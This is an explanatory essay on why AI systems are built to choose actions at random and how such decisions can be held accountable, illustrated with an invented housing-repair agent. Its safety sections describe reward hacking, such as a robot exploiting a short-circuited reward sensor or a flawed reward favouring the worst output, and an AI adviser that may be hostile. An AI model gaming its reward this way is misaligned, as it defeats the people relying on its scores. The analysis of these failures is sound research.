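# Deliberately randomized AI decisions and how to hold them accountable

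## What a random decision is and what accountability requires

An AI decision is deliberately randomized when the system's designers built it to choose its action by chance. Language models do this when they write text, and so do many programs that play games or choose which advertisement to show. Accountability means that whoever holds power over people should have to answer to somebody for how they used it. This is hard to apply to randomized decisions, as an invented example shows.

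A housing authority has an AI agent that handles reports of broken heating. This repair agent can do one of three things with a report: send an engineer today, book a visit for this week, or close the report without a visit. From the tenant's message and the authority's records it estimates a value for each action, a single number for how well things are likely to turn out. Take a report where the values come out at 1.0 for the engineer, 0.9 for the booked visit and 0.2 for closing. (Closing scores above zero because some reports are duplicates and some boilers come back on by themselves.)

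The rule that leads from a situation to an action is the agent's policy. One obvious policy takes the action with the highest value every time, and under it every tenant with this report gets an engineer today. A stochastic policy gives probabilities to several actions and then draws one. The repair agent has a stochastic policy of a very common type, the softmax policy:

probability of an action = exp(beta × its value) ÷ the sum of exp(beta × value) over all the actions

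Here exp is the exponential function and beta is a number that sets how strongly the policy favours better actions. Some training objectives lead to exactly this formula, and in other systems the designer writes it in. In *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory*, Gao and Pavel (2017) call beta the inverse temperature and note that other authors work with its reciprocal. That reciprocal is the "temperature" that users of language models can often adjust, so a high temperature means a low beta. The three actions become equally likely as beta approaches zero, and all the probability moves onto the best action as beta grows without limit.

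| Action | Estimated value | exp(5 × value) | Probability at beta 5 | Probability at beta 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send an engineer today | 1.0 | 148.4 | 61.5% | 88.1% |
| Book a visit this week | 0.9 | 90.0 | 37.3% | 11.9% |
| Close the report | 0.2 | 2.7 | 1.1% | about 1 in 10 million |

Suppose an authority receives 100,000 reports like this one each year. At beta 5, the agent closes about 1,127 of them, give or take a few dozen, although those tenants have the same broken heating and the same estimated values as the roughly 61,500 who get an engineer that day. At beta 20, the agent would close one such report about once a century on average, but nearly 12,000 tenants a year would still get the booked visit instead of the engineer.

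The probabilities depend only on the gaps between the values, so adding the same amount to all three changes nothing, as Gao and Pavel point out. The odds of one action against another are exp(beta × the gap). At beta 5, the engineer is favored over closing the report by about 55 to 1, and at beta 20 by almost nine million to 1. If the authority scored its actions out of 10 instead of out of 1, a beta of 5 would have the same effect as a beta of 50 on the current scale, and the agent would practically never close this report. Because beta's effect depends on the scale of the values, an inspector learns very little from beta alone.

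The formula also gives every action a probability above zero for any finite beta. An authority that wants no report of this type closed at random therefore has to remove closing from the list of actions.

Gao and Pavel describe in passing another way to get the same behaviour. The agent adds separate random noise to each value, drawn from a Gumbel distribution whose scale is set by beta, and then takes the action with the highest total. This gives exactly the softmax probabilities. A supplier could therefore truthfully describe the same agent as "drawing lots" or as "always taking the top score", with a note that the scores include noise. The second description sounds much more respectable, and anyone who has to judge such a system should probably ask which numbers the designers added noise to.

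### Where the random number comes from

The draw is the random event that selects one action according to the policy's probabilities. The program fetches a random number between 0 and 1, which is the only random part of the decision. It sends an engineer if the number is below 0.615, books a visit if it is between 0.615 and 0.989, and closes the report if it is higher.

The number usually comes from a pseudo-random generator, a fixed procedure that computes a long sequence of seemingly random numbers from a starting number called the seed. The same seed gives the same sequence, and therefore the same draws. Physical randomness comes from measuring something in the world. *Recommendation for RBG Constructions* (2025), guidance on random bit generators from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists thermal noise and radioactive decay among the usable phenomena. In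 June 2025 NIST also described a public service that measures pairs of entangled photons 250,000 times a second and distils the results into batches of 512 random bits. NIST suggested that people could use these to pick jurors or run public lotteries. A physical source has no seed from which to recompute the number, so the number is lost unless somebody records it.

The seed settles every number in advance, but the agent's decision to close a report can still be random to a tenant who cannot predict it. The computer scientist Oded Goldreich explains why in *Pseudorandomness* (2000), where Alice tosses a coin and Bob guesses how it will land. If Bob has to guess before the toss, he is right half the time. If he guesses while the coin is spinning, its motion has already settled the result in principle, but he cannot measure the motion and is still right only half the time. Instruments that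 record the motion perfectly do not help him if he has no time to work through the readings. His guesses improve only when a fast enough computer solves the equations for him. The coin behaves the same way throughout, so Goldreich concludes that randomness is relative to an observer's information and computing resources.

Modern generators use the same idea. Goldreich defines a generator as good enough if no efficient procedure can tell its output from truly random bits. NIST sets a similar goal against an adversary with limited data and computing power.

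For the repair agent, a pseudo-random number can therefore serve as chance for a tenant who sees neither the seed nor the generator's internal state, because that tenant cannot predict a closure any better than the policy's 1.1% allows. A supplier employee who sees both, like Bob with the computer, could work out which upcoming number falls above 0.989 and, with some control over the order of the queue, keep a friend's report from being assigned that number. Access to the seed matters much more here than the physics of the source.

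### Things people mistake for deliberate randomness

Several other kinds of variation look much the same from outside.

Hardware can change a system's output without anyone having set a probability for the change. Processors may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which slightly changes the rounding and occasionally flips the answer.

Two trained models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about a particular tenant. Even if each model always gives the same answer about that tenant, the result is a matter of luck, because it depends on which model the authority installed.

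Human judgement is inconsistent too. Two housing officers may treat the same report differently, and so may one officer on two different days. A researcher could estimate how often each decision occurs, but the officers aren't following that frequency when they decide.

Finally, chance affects what happens after the action. The repair agent may send an engineer whose van breaks down, leaving the flat cold. This could equally have happened under a policy with no randomness.

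The deliberate case differs because the 1.1% existed as a number inside the system before the agent acted, and somebody could have changed it.

### Accountability

Most recent work on AI borrows its definition of accountability from public administration. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify what it did to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An actor can be a person or an organisation, and a forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a superior or even a journalist.

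In the repair agent's case, a tenant whose report it closed could go to a housing ombudsman. The authority would have to give the ombudsman the estimated values, the beta, the resulting probabilities and the number drawn. The ombudsman could then ask why closing the report was an option at all, or why the authority chose a beta of 5. After that, the ombudsman would judge the case, possibly with consequences. Bovens prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" partly because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone but are still good at getting things put right.

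*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) collects from the literature several remedies short of punishment, including correcting the error, paying compensation and guaranteeing that the failure will not happen again. The guarantee is hard to give when the system is randomized. The authority can send the engineer late and pay for the cold nights, but it cannot honestly promise the tenant that the failure will not recur unless it changes the policy. While closing the report remains an option and beta stays at 5, the next identical report has the same 1.1% chance of being closed.

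Bovens also separates accountability from transparency and control, which are easily confused with it here. If the authority publishes its beta on a website, it is being transparent, but this falls short of accountability because no particular forum has to scrutinise the number. A manager who raises beta from 5 to 20 is exercising control. That may well be the right thing to do, but it directs the agent's conduct in advance without anyone having to explain it.

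The actor is the authority, perhaps together with its supplier, and not the software. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, writes that in too many cases people cannot question today's AI or discuss anything with it, let alone sanction it. Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, applies Bovens's stages to algorithms in government and places responsibility with the people who supply, buy and use them. Busuioc wrote mainly about systems that advise an official who then decides, where a forum has to examine both the advice and what the official did with it. The repair agent acts without such an official, so the forum questions the policy directly. Cranefield and Oren would like software agents to give accounts of themselves one day. But even a very articulate repair agent could add little about a particular draw beyond the probabilities and the number.

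Accountability has many competing definitions. Cranefield and Oren cite a review by Kaba of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations, which found 113 distinct conceptions of it. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) finds a similar spread in writing about AI. Broad definitions call a system accountable when all its features are justifiable to everyone concerned, while narrow ones require only that somebody can check the system against existing law or trace how it performed. *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) draws a related distinction between accountability as a virtue that an official or agency displays and accountability as a mechanism that others can use to call the official or agency to account.

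Whether the repair agent counts as accountable depends on which meaning is used. Under the narrow reading it easily does, since an authority that logs its seeds can trace every closed report to a number above 0.989. Under the broad reading it does only if random closure is justifiable to the tenants, which is the point in dispute. Bovens's relation is more useful than either reading because one can check whether it exists without first settling that dispute. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, prefers it for the related reason that it specifies to whom the actor must answer, on what grounds, against what standards and with what consequences. However, the relation does not supply the standards themselves, a point Lechterman makes about theories of accountability in general. Any standard for a fair or acceptable draw must therefore come from another source.

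Lechterman, following the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, also distinguishes two ways of owing an account. An agent in the everyday sense, such as an employee or a contractor, owes an account to whoever delegated the task, on the terms they agreed. Anyone who harms others can also owe an account to the people harmed, whether or not there is a contract. Suppose the supplier's contract requires that at least 98% of reports like this one lead to a visit. At beta 5 the figure is 98.9%, so the supplier has met its obligation to the authority and can use the totals to show it. But the totals don't give the 1,127 tenants the account they may be owed, because their complaint isn't about the totals.

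The designer chose the probabilities, but nobody chose the outcome. The designer can give reasons, good or bad, for the 1.1% chance of closing, but can explain why it happened to this tenant and not the one next door only by citing the number that came up. *Follow the Norm* (2026) counts bugs arising from probabilistic outputs among the barriers to AI accountability, but this closure was not a bug, since the agent did what its design allowed. There is also someone to answer for it. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) studies arrangements in which no actor can fill the answering role, but a housing authority plainly can, even if it did not intend the result. Lechterman reports Helen Nissenbaum's view that people can be accountable for what their subordinates, pets or machines do even when they are not responsible for it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026)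 likewise separates owing reasons for a harm from deserving blame for it. The authority therefore owes the tenant reasons, but the reasons it has are about the policy and would be exactly the same if the tenant had got an engineer that afternoon.

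## Why designers make an AI choose at random

The authority's reasons are all reasons for the policy, so the policy needs good ones, and at first sight it has none. By the repair agent's own estimates, its choices at beta 5 are worth 0.954 on average, while sending an engineer every time is worth 1.0. The problem is general. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (Painter, Baioumy and colleagues, 2024) restates a standard theorem that a fully observed decision problem always has a deterministic optimal policy. In a fully observed problem, the agent sees everything about the present situation that affects what happens next.

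Any case for drawing at random therefore has to add something to the objective or show that the agent faces a different kind of problem. (Fairness between tenants may be a reason too, but it concerns what people are owed and not how well the agent performs.)

### A bonus for spreading the probabilities

The usual addition is entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probabilities. To compute it, multiply each action's probability by the probability's natural logarithm, add up the results and change the sign. Entropy is zero when one action has all the probability. With three actions it can reach about 1.10, when all three are equally likely. The designer looks for the policy that maximizes

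expected value + (1/beta) × entropy

The softmax formula follows in four steps. Write Q for an action's estimated value and p for its probability.

1. Adding a little probability to an action changes the objective at the rate Q − (1/beta) × (log p + 1).
2. At the maximum this rate is the same for every action, because otherwise the designer could still gain by moving probability from an action with a lower rate to one with a higher rate. Call the common rate c.
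3. Solving for p gives log p = beta × Q − (beta × c + 1), so p is exp(beta × Q) times a constant that all the actions share.
4. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the constant is 1 divided by the sum of exp(beta × Q) over all the actions.

The objective is strictly concave, so it has only one maximum. For the repair agent at beta 5, the softmax policy has an expected value of 0.954 and a bonus of 0.143, for a total of 1.097. Always sending the engineer has an expected value of 1.0 and no bonus. Choosing each action a third of the time has an expected value of 0.7 and a bonus of 0.220, for a total of 0.920.

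The first step also explains why the probability of closing the report never reaches zero. As p approaches zero, log p falls without limit, so raising p slightly above zero always adds more to the bonus than it takes from the expected value. The agent closes 1,127 reports a year because of the bonus, and never estimated that closing was a good idea.

The derivation therefore leaves open why a designer would want the bonus. One reason is that spread-out choices help the agent learn, but several of the other reasons below require the agent to keep choosing at random after deployment.

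### Staying close to a reference model

Developers of language models use a related objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a model trained on the reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Developers therefore usually subtract from the reward a penalty for drifting from a reference policy, often the model as it was before this stage of training.

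The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(p ÷ reference probability) under the new policy. The objective becomes

expected reward − beta' × KL divergence

where beta' is the weight of the penalty. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on adapting language models to individual users, sets out the maximization in full. The steps are the same as before with log(p ÷ reference probability) in place of log p, and the result is

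probability = reference probability × exp(reward/beta') ÷ the sum of the same product over all outputs

If the reference gives every output the same probability, this is the softmax policy with beta equal to 1/beta'. Papers on language models usually call the penalty's weight beta too, which can be confusing because a high value there keeps the model close to its reference, while a high beta in the softmax formula makes the highest-scoring output more likely.

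Suppose the repair agent's reference imitates the authority's housing officers, who used to send an engineer for 20% of such reports, book a visit for 79% and close 1%. With beta' at 0.2, the agent sends an engineer 29.4% of the time, books a visit 70.5% of the time and closes 0.027% of reports. That is about 27 closures a year instead of 1,127, but sending an engineer is no longer the most likely outcome. What happens to a tenant now depends in large part on the officers' old habits, so anyone who questions the policy needs to see the reference as well as the values and beta'.

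The reference can also rule out responses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as the penalty's weight goes to zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those the reference supports. If the officers had never closed such a report, the agent wouldn't either, whatever the value of beta'.

*Advantage Matching* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason, still starts from the optimum this formula gives. But a trained model may differ considerably from that optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that mark answers only as valid or invalid, and networks that cannot represent the ideal distribution exactly. It predicts that, with a small KL penalty, training will then move towards a policy that gives nearly all its probability to a few valid answers, or even one. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode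 Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this narrowing to maximizing expected reward, which the KL penalty only opposes. I would therefore measure a trained model's probabilities rather than infer them from the formula.

The penalty applies during training. Afterwards, an operator can have the model sample its outputs at random or always choose the most probable one. The penalty helps developers get a usable model from an imperfect reward, and it protects users from answers that merely score well with the reward model.

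### Can axioms justify the softmax form?

Both derivations get the exponential from a logarithm they assume in the objective, so they can't explain why entropy should be the measure of spread. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) tries to derive both the entropy measure and the exponential form from more basic principles.

The obstacle is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected utility theory. Under its independence axiom, a lottery is worth the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. By that rule, the repair agent's policy is worth 0.954 and the entropy bonus is a mistake. Pitis replies that the rule fails to distinguish chance, which the world imposes on the agent (such as whether the engineer's van breaks down), from choice, which is the agent's own selection of an action. An agent that chooses for itself could still adapt and choose differently,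 and Pitis assigns this freedom a value beyond the average outcome. Pitis therefore applies averaging only to chance and uses other axioms for choice.

There are four axioms:

- **Expected utility:** the usual theory holds for lotteries over fixed plans, in which all the randomness comes from the world.
- **Dynamic consistency:** the agent ranks two plans that begin with the same action by what it expects to follow that action.
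- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA):** the odds between two actions depend only on the gap between their values. An action's probability depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it.
- **Monotonicity:** better actions get higher probabilities, and improving an action never makes the menu worth less.

Pitis considers an agent that has at least three actions and discounts the future. Pitis proves that such an agent satisfies these axioms exactly when it follows a softmax policy for some positive beta and values its set of available actions at their expected value under that policy plus 1/beta times the policy's entropy.

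The repair agent illustrates the first step of the proof. The odds of the engineer against closing must equal the odds of the engineer against the booked visit times the odds of the booked visit against closing. The gaps in value are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.7 respectively, so the first gap is the sum of the other two. The function that turns gaps into odds must therefore turn sums into products, and the only increasing functions that do so are exponentials. At beta 5 the odds are 1.65 × 33.1 = 54.6. The next step builds a menu by adding the same actions in different orders. The menu's final value can't depend on the order, so the loss from removing an action of probability p must be −(1/beta) × log(1 − p). Summing these amounts produces the entropy bonus. The last step uses the menu's value in the usual recursion for decisions over time.

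The argument fails with only two actions, because many other increasing functions of the gap also satisfy the conditions. The softmax form is therefore a convention for a system that only decides between "visit" and "no visit".

The theorem depends heavily on the second half of IIA, about the value that a menu loses, which Pitis calls a strong assumption. For the repair agent, removing the option to close the report lowers the menu's value by 0.0023 under the theorem. Yet the average value of the agent's actions rises from 0.954 to 0.962, because it no longer closes any reports. The two figures move in opposite directions because the theorem's measure also includes the value of the agent's freedom to choose, which a tenant in a cold flat has no obvious reason to care about. Pitis assumes that choice has value and describes adopting this premise as a design decision. The axioms don't fix beta,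 although beta matters more to tenants than the shape of the formula. Pitis proves that the actual expected return of these policies never falls as beta rises.

IIA gives poor results when some actions are near-copies of each other. Pitis gives the example of a language model with 11 equally good responses, 10 of which are paraphrases of one another. The softmax policy gives the paraphrases about 91% of the probability and the one different response about 9%. A harmless-looking software update could cause the same problem in the repair agent. If the supplier replaces "book a visit this week" with five separate actions, one for each weekday and each valued at 0.9, the chance of an engineer coming today drops from 61.5% to 24.7%, even though the tenant's situation, the values and beta are unchanged.

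The remedy Pitis describes, the nested logit model, groups similar actions, picks a group at random, and then picks an action at random from that group, but someone still has to decide which actions count as similar.

Where IIA fits, the theorem mostly benefits designers, who can add or remove actions without recalibrating the odds among the rest. It applies to random choices in deployment as well as in training, but it specifies only what form the randomness takes once a designer has decided to randomize. As Pitis says, the usual practical reasons for randomizing do not by themselves single out softmax, entropy or any particular beta.

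### Learning which actions work

One of those practical reasons is exploration. An agent that always acts on its current best guess may never discover that the guess is wrong. In the standard model, the bandit problem, a player faces several slot machines with unknown payouts, plays one at a time and sees only what that machine pays. If the repair agent's estimate of 0.9 for booked visits is too low, an agent that always sends an engineer will never collect the evidence to correct it.

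One solution is to draw actions from a softmax, so that the agent tries every action now and then. Another is Thompson sampling, in which the agent keeps a probability distribution over how good each action might be, draws one value from each distribution and takes the action with the highest value. The agent tries uncertain actions often at first and less often as evidence comes in.

Thompson sampling breaks IIA, as Pitis shows with three actions. Action A is worth 2 or 5, action B is worth 0 or 4, each with equal probability, and action C is always worth 3. With only A and B available, A has the higher value in three of the four equally likely combinations, so the odds of choosing A over B are 3 to 1. When C is added, A has the highest value in two combinations, and B and C in one each, so the odds of A against B fall to 2 to 1. I think this counts against IIA as a universal standard at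 least as much as it counts against Thompson sampling.

An agent can explore without choosing at random. Upper confidence bound methods add a bonus to each action's estimate, which shrinks as the agent tries that action more often, and choose the action with the highest total. In the version Painter and colleagues describe, the bonus is a constant times the square root of [log(total trials) ÷ (trials of this action)]. Suppose the constant is 0.5 and the agent has handled 1,000 reports, 950 with an engineer and 50 with a booked visit. The engineer's total is 1.04 and the booked visit's is 1.09, so the next tenant gets a booked visit, which anyone with the records could have predicted.

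But such methods can be slow. Painter and colleagues use a chain of ten decisions as an example. At each decision, the agent can either stop and collect a reward or continue towards a final reward of 1.0. The reward for stopping is 0.9 at the first decision and falls by 0.1 at each later one. A search based on upper confidence bounds settles on the 0.9 and would need an astronomical number of trials to correct this. A search that uses softmax draws and an entropy bonus finds the 1.0 quickly.

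They then lower the final reward to 0.5, which makes stopping at once the best choice. With a temperature of 1, the second search now recommends carrying on, with an estimated value of about 2.74 against 0.9 for stopping, because every later decision adds another entropy bonus. Running more trials does not correct this. They solve the problem by keeping the softmax draws during the search but scoring actions by their ordinary values.

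All of those draws happen inside a simulator, and the agent then takes the single best action it found. An authority with a good simulator of heating repairs could explore in the same way, without randomizing decisions about real tenants. If the agent can learn only from live reports, some tenants have to receive the less promising action, whether a random draw or a formula selects them. Later tenants get most of the benefit, which raises the question of whether people must consent to being experimented on.

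### Situations the agent cannot tell apart

The theorem about deterministic policies assumes that the agent sees everything relevant. Pitis cites a 1994 result by Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan for cases where the agent sees less. Among policies that react only to what the agent currently observes, a randomized one can then beat every deterministic one.

Suppose half of all heating failures need a boiler engineer and half need an electrician. The tenants' messages look identical, and the agent keeps no record of earlier visits. If it always sends a boiler engineer, half the tenants never get their heating back. If it tosses a coin each time, every tenant eventually gets the right person, after an average of two visits.

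This draw has to happen at deployment, and it helps the tenant who is subject to it, which is unusual among the reasons here. But an agent that remembers whom it sent last time can do better by sending the other person next. No tenant then needs more than two visits, and the average is 1.5. An ombudsman could reasonably ask why the agent has no memory before accepting a draw for this reason.

### Opponents who can predict the agent

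The theorem also assumes that the world does not react to the policy. In rock-paper-scissors, a player with a fixed rule loses every round to an opponent who knows the rule, while a player who picks each move with probability one third breaks even on average against any opponent. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy.

Computer scientists use the same defence. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) mentions Quicksort, a sorting method that is fast on average but very slow on certain inputs. A common variant first shuffles its input randomly, so that a badly arranged input no longer guarantees a slow run.

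Suppose the repair agent also chooses which ten of every hundred finished jobs the authority inspects, and a contractor saves £50 by skimping on a job. If the agent always chooses the ten most expensive jobs, the contractor can skimp on the other ninety without risk. If it chooses at random, every job has a 10% chance of inspection, so a £600 fine makes skimping cost £60 on average, more than the £50 it saves.

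The draw must happen at deployment and stay secret until the contractor has finished the job. The authority can publish its policy, including the 10% figure, and still have the protection. Tenants and the authority gain at the expense of dishonest contractors. This reasoning probably doesn't justify closing heating reports at random, because unpredictable decisions don't stop boilers from breaking.

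The opponent might also be the AI. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study a designer who chooses which facts about patients to give to an AI that may be helpful or hostile. The AI reports how those facts relate to the need for treatment, and the designer treats a group of patients if the reported probability of need is at least one half. At exactly one half, the designer could toss a coin instead of always treating. Fudenberg and Liang prove that this never helps, because for any coin, the designer could do at least as well without it by choosing some set of facts, in both the best and the worst case.

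Because the coin flip is independent of what the AI reports, it only weakens the AI's influence, whether helpful or harmful, and the designer can do the same by revealing less. If only a quarter of patients need treatment and the facts single out 1% of them, a hostile AI can cause wrong treatment for at most that 1%. The result covers only coin flips between tied options, made by the person taking the advice, so it isn't an argument against random inspections. It does suggest looking for a direct limit on an untrusted system before adding randomness to its decisions.

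### Scores that may be wrong

In AI safety, the most important reason to randomize is that the scores may be wrong. A score can track quality well across ordinary outputs but be wrong for a rare one, and a system that searches for the highest score will tend to find that error. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three outputs, which a reference model produces 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the learned reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward ranks the two common outputs correctly but scores the worst output highest, so a system that maximizes the reward always picks the worst output.

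Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilizers to address this problem. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a program built to make money on the stock market, whose objective ignores whether it causes a crash. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the exact definition. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction q of a reference distribution, and draws from that fraction in proportion to the reference probabilities. When q is 1, it imitates the reference distribution, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer.

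Suppose an error in the repair agent's records gives closing a report a score of 1.1, perhaps because closed reports generate no follow-up costs, while its true value is still 0.2. With the housing officers' 20%, 79% and 1% as the reference and q = 0.1, the quantilizer keeps the highest-scoring ten percentage points of the officers' choices. Closing now ranks highest and fills one of those points, and sending an engineer ranks next and fills the other nine. The agent therefore closes 10% of reports and sends an engineer to the rest.

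| Policy | Reports closed, with the error | Average true value, with the error | Average true value, without the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the top score | 100% | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| Softmax, beta 5 | 50.6% | 0.576 | 0.954 |
| KL penalty, beta' 0.2 | 2.4% | 0.912 | 0.929 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 10% | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| Imitate the officers | 1% | 0.913 | 0.913 |

Plain softmax limits the damage only slightly. Compared with the maximizer, it loses 0.046 per report when the scores are right and gains 0.376 when they contain this error, so it does better on average only if the chance of such an error is above about 11%. The quantilizer loses nothing when the scores are right, because the engineer alone then fills its top tenth and no random draw is needed.

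The quantilizer limits the harm from scoring errors because it can make no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference. The average overestimate for its choices is therefore at most 1/q times the average overestimate for the officers' choices. Here the average overestimate is 0.009 for the officers (a 1% chance of an error of 0.9) and 0.09 for the quantilizer.

How well a quantilizer limits the harm from an error therefore depends on the reference. If the officers had closed 10% of these reports instead of 1%, the same quantilizer would close every one of them while the error lasted.

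Carey finds that the guarantee also depends on a limit to how far the score can underrate an action. If the score can overrate actions only up to a limit but can underrate them without limit, either imitation or plain maximization offers a better guarantee. In experiments, quantilizers beat agents trained to maximize the flawed score on each of three adapted video-game tasks. They did less well against simple imitation. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 clearly beat imitation on a hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on a car task and on pinball, the only task for which the theory offered a guarantee.

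Everitt and colleagues reach a sharper result for an agent that learns from rewards and can stay in any state. Some states are corrupt, meaning that the reward the agent observes there is wrong. One of their examples is a household robot that gets maximum reward in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor. Their agent explores every state, picks one at random from those with high observed reward, and stays there. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and good states are plentiful, it loses at most about 0.06 of the best possible reward per step, while the other agents they study can lose nearly all of it. They add that choosing at random helps because corrupt states tend to be the ones a reward-maximizing agent would choose, and that it would not help if corrupt states were scattered at random.

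Softmax has no comparable guarantee. In their counterexample, one action leads to a sound state with an observed reward just below 1, and all the others lead to a single corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. With ten actions, a softmax policy ends up in the corrupt state at least nine times in ten, whatever the value of beta. As with paraphrases, the problem is that softmax weights each action separately, even when several lead to the same state. The quantilizing agent chooses at random between the two states rather than among the ten actions, so it ends up in the corrupt state half the time. They say the general version of their agent, for problems where it can't simply stay put, is unsuitable for practical use.

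A quantilizer must draw at random during deployment because its cap limits probabilities. The draw benefits the people whom the wrong score would have hurt. How often the agent draws also matters. If it draws again for each report, the error closes about a tenth of them. An agent that drew once and kept the result, like the one in Everitt and colleagues' paper, would have a 10% chance of closing them all.

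More recent work on language models supports moderation in optimizing a score, but offers less support for randomness itself. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) computes an example in which optimizing a flawed score harder first raises the true reward from 0.3085 to about 0.666, then lowers it to 0.398. With a different flawed score, the true reward falls from the start. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes four patterns, including one where the true reward rises throughout and one where it dips before improving, so no single strength of optimization is safe for every score. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), which blends several models to limit the same problem, notes that the true reward sometimes approaches its best value only as the output becomes deterministic. Designers can also correct the score itself. *From Curiosity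 to Caution* (2026) studies systems that generate several answers and keep the highest-scoring one, and proves in a simplified setting that a pessimistic adjustment to the scores improves the choice.

A different response is to stop maximizing. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) describe agents that aim to bring certain expected totals into an acceptable range, called an aspiration. One example is buying ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, for at most a euro each. Such an agent may need to randomize because a target can lie between the results of the available actions. Suppose sending an engineer today costs £200 and booking a visit costs £80. If the authority wants to spend an average of £120 per report, the agent can send an engineer today with probability one third and book a visit otherwise.

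Quantilizers work with a single score, while these agents can handle several measures at once. Many policies usually meet the same aspiration, so Dima and colleagues choose among them using safety criteria, such as a preference for more conservative actions. The random choice happens at deployment and mainly serves whoever set the target. It is also unnecessary for a run of identical reports, since sending an engineer to every third tenant gives the same average.

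In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) design an agent to increase people's power to reach a wide range of possible goals. The agent estimates this power without knowing anyone's actual goals. They keep beta finite for two of the reasons above. They want the agent to explore, and their metric may miss some subtle but important aspect of power that a full maximizer might drive to a terrible level.

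The policy is soft, but it makes an action's probability proportional to (−value) to the power −beta instead of using the softmax formula. All the values are negative. At beta 5, the odds of choosing an action valued at −1 over one valued at −2 are 32 to 1, and they stay the same if both values double. Under softmax, the odds would be 148 to 1, and doubling the values would square them.

In a small grid world, Heitzig and Potham raised beta from 1 to 5 during training. In all five runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside so that a human could pass. The experiment tested whether the robot would learn to cooperate, so the claim that a finite beta guards against gaps in the metric still rests on argument. That claim matters to anyone who has to defend the final beta of 5, because once the agent has finished learning, exploration is no longer a reason to choose at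 random, but the metric may be just as incomplete as before.

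## Whether a random decision can be reproduced

Even if the designer had a good reason to use a random draw, the tenant whose report the agent closed may doubt that a draw took place. An official could have closed the report by hand and blamed the software. The natural check is to rerun the decision and see whether the result is the same, but "the same" can mean two things for a system that draws at random.

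Exact replay means running a past decision again and getting the identical output. For example, if somebody gives the repair agent the same report, settings and random number, say 0.993, the agent closes the report again. Distributional reproducibility means getting the same probabilities over outputs across many runs, though single outputs differ. The ombudsman would submit the report thousands of times with fresh random numbers and find that the agent closes it about 1.1% of the time.

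A system can have either property without the other. If the agent takes its numbers from a physical source and nobody records them, the closure rate stays at 1.1% every year, but no single closure can be replayed. If the supplier instead retrains the agent every night and archives each version with its random numbers, every past decision can be replayed exactly, but the same report might have a 1.1% chance of closure in January and a 4% chance in June.

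### What exact replay needs

The draw is the easy part to reproduce, because anyone with the three values, the beta and the random number can redo the repair agent's choice on a pocket calculator. Having only the seed is less convenient, because when one generator serves the whole queue, the number each report gets depends on the order of the calls. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, therefore recommends computing each random number from the identifiers of the run and the step, so that the order makes no difference.

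The values are harder. Suppose a language model reads the tenant's message, looks up the boiler's service record and writes several paragraphs of reasoning before it arrives at 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2. To replay all of that, the authority needs:

- the exact version of the model, and of the tokenizer that cuts text into the units (tokens) the model reads and writes
- the full input, including the supplier's standing instructions
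- the sampling settings, such as the temperature
- the seed, and the rule that assigns random numbers to requests
- the software that runs the model, with its version and numerical precision
- the type of hardware, and how the operator divided the work among processors
- the state of the server, meaning which other requests it was processing and what it had stored from earlier ones
- the result of every tool call, such as the service record as it stood that day

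The logged settings needed to reproduce a decision can be wrong. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed 2,957 runs of AI agents on invented financial cases. For one provider's models, the logs showed a temperature of zero, but the program never sent a temperature, so the models ran on the provider's default. Anyone replaying those runs from the logs would have used the wrong setting.

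Tool results cause a separate problem because the world changes between runs. If an engineer has since fixed the boiler, a second lookup returns a different record. Khatchadourian distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay, in which the experimenter supplies frozen responses. Those responses don't cover calls the agent didn't make the first time, so the experimenter also needs a rule for handling new calls.

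*The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a design for auditable agents that also stores the model's responses. When a replayed request matches a recorded one, the system returns the stored response instead of calling the model, which makes replay reliable. Replay can then show what the surrounding program did with the model's answer, but it gives no evidence that the model would produce that answer again.

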